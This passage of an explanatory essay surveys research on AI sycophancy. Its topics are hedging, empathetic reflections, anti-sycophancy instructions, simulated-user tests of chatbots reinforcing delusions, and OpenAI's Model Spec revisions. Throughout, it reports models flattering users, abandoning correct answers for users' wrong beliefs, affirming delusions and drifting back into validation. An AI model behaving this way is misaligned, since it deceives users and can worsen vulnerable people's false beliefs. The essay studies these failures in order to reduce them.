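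People tend to enjoy such replies less, even when they feel they have learned more from them. If Dana did cause the delay, hearing the other side could also weaken a correct belief. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) cites research showing that contradicting a delusion is often ineffective, so the results for conspiracy theories may not carry over to people with delusions.

### Stating uncertainty

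In 2025, OpenAI told models to express uncertainty whenever it would or should influence what the user does. It ranked outcomes from best to worst:

1. A confident right answer
2. A hedged right answer
3. No answer
4. A hedged wrong answer
5. A confident wrong answer

People respond to hedging, as they did to the disclaimer in the medication experiment, but it helps only if the assistant hedges on the answers that are likely to be wrong.

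It is difficult to get a model to show understanding without unduly raising a user's confidence. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) gave Qwen, Doubao and DeepSeek questions along with a user's mistaken belief, then added an instruction against sycophancy. The instruction reduced shifts from a correct answer to the user's wrong one by up to 6.5 percentage points in some settings. But when the models answered without reasoning first, 21.8% of DeepSeek's correct answers and 20.9% of Doubao's became uncertain. Reasoning reduced this problem, but Qwen and Doubao then changed about 20% of their uncertain answers to wrong ones.

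In the reply about Dana, the assistant is uncertain about a specific piece of advice. It has good general reasons to expect trouble from an email to the whole team, but little basis for predicting how a private talk will go. If it says this right after a reflection, the user is less likely to assume that an assistant that understood what happened also knows what will work. This is a reasonable guess, but nobody seems to have tested it.

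### Leaving reflections out, and reasons to keep them

Assistants may reflect too often because they misjudge what users want. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) had models state their assumptions about users. The models were especially likely to assume that users wanted emotional support, belonging or companionship, and these assumptions were linked to more sycophantic replies.

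Someone who asks how to find out when an email arrived needs the steps. A sentence about how stressful their week must have been doesn't help, and some users find such sentences patronizing. Judging by the conspiracy experiments, an assistant that leaves out the warmth may also lose little persuasive power.

There is still a good case for keeping some reflections. They catch errors, which matters most when a misreading would be dangerous, as with a question about two medicines. They can also comfort people, as validation comforted the angry workers.

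A colder assistant doesn't necessarily give better advice. Training a model to be warm can make it less accurate, but deleting the sympathetic opening from a finished reply doesn't improve the advice that follows.

Users who want a chatbot to listen may also leave a cold assistant, and some of them will presumably switch to one that agrees with everything. No one knows how many would.

A rule that limits reflections to emotional conversations also needs a way to recognize those conversations. The message about Dana, for example, is worded as a question about an email. Briefly acknowledging the public blame and then saying what the assistant can't know seems a better default there than ignoring the blame or writing three sentences of sympathy.

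### One added instruction

Developers can try to make many of these changes at once by adding an instruction that the model reads before every conversation. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) tests two such instructions. The gentler one is to consider whether a claim is correct before agreeing, and the blunter one is to treat the user's claims as "hypotheses to evaluate, not as instructions to agree". Neither mentions sympathy or paraphrase, so a model could follow both and still open every reply with a reflection.

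In a simulation from October 2026, Georgia Tech researchers reportedly reduced replies that reinforced delusions by 73.8% by adding one instruction. This is a relative reduction, so the rate could have fallen from 50% of replies to 13%, or from 5% to 1.3%. In either case, more than a quarter of the harmful replies would remain.

*The Silicon Mirror* (2026) shows how much the starting rate matters. On 437 questions designed to draw out false answers, Claude Sonnet 4 gave 42 sycophantic replies without safeguards and 9 with a static safeguard. That is a relative reduction of 78.6%, but a drop of only 7.5 percentage points, because the starting rate was 9.6%. A more elaborate system that adapted to the user reduced the number to 6, but the difference between 9 and 6 could easily be chance.

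#### What simulated users can and cannot show

A simulated user is usually another language model playing a part. In *AI Psychosis* (2026), for instance, GPT-5 was given examples of a person's writing and told to answer in that style in one to three sentences. In *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), the simulated user follows a planned course. In turns 7 to 9, the user's delusion grows stronger and the user starts to shut out other viewpoints. In turns 10 to 12, the user proposes to act on the delusion.

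With scripted users, researchers can apply the same pressure to a model with and without an added instruction and compare its replies. They can do this thousands of times without exposing anyone who is ill to a chatbot that might make them worse. But a user scripted to become more delusional by turn 9 will do so even if the chatbot answers perfectly at turn 6, so the test can't show whether a better reply would have changed a real person's mind.

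*The Dynamics of Delusion* raises the more basic question of whether chatbots affect users' delusions much. Some researchers think that the two strengthen each other's false beliefs, while others suspect that the delusions would have developed in much the same way whatever the chatbot wrote. A reply that appears to encourage a delusion doesn't show which view is right. Moore and colleagues improved on earlier tests by using real conversations, but their tests still can't show how the people in those transcripts would have reacted to the new replies.

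A simulation can mislead even as a measure of what models write, because researchers usually test models through the API, the interface for programmers, rather than the product the public uses. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* compared the two in 56 conversations of 20 turns each and found large differences in how the same models behaved.

An improvement also may not last. Luthra (2026), in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, told models to "be honest" at the fourth turn of a conversation with a simulated user. The models pushed back, but within a few turns they drifted into affirming the user's claims again, although they criticized the same claims correctly in isolation. Luthra suspects that a model's own earlier validating replies cause this drift, but hasn't tested this, and ran most of the interventions on one small model, Claude Haiku 5.5. An instruction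 present from the first turn might have a more lasting effect, but a test of it should still report the last replies separately from the first.

Not every model gets worse as a conversation goes on. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, gave models a long simulated conversation as background before scoring their next reply. According to Futurism's *Hammer of Witches*, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were far less likely to validate delusions than the worst models, and their safeguards seemed to strengthen with more conversation history.

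### What developers have changed

In early 2025, OpenAI's *sharing the latest model spec* described its models' default style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful." That April, OpenAI had to withdraw a flattering update to GPT-4o, which The AI Downside's *Why AI Agrees With You* (2026) calls openly obsequious. By October, the Model Spec said that a model could empathize with why a user might hold a view but could not change its own position just to agree, a distinction close to the one between validation and agreement. In March 2026, Guo and Wolfe's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* presented tests of how well OpenAI's models follow the Spec.

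OpenAI rewrote the Spec again in October 2026, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new version rests on five values, including honesty about what the model is uncertain of, and drops much of the detailed style guidance, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI admits that its current models don't yet fully live up to the new version, the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) reports in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026).

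Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, describes Anthropic's published constitution for Claude as relying more on character and virtue than on rules of action. Outsiders can fairly easily check replies against a rule about changing one's position, but a model can follow the rule and still flatter. Good character would also guard against flattery, but it is much harder to test for. Mowshowitz regrets that OpenAI treated kindness and love of humanity as matters of style and removed them.

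The new Spec includes a case much like Dana's. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI writes that a user might, on reflection, regret sending an angry email. The model can raise this and help the user think it over, but should not treat its own prediction as a decision the user has already made. This supports advising against the email while leaving the choice to the user. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and don't help with hard cases. The quoted passage doesn't address the hard part of this case, which is how much sympathy the model should show for the anger when it has heard only one side.
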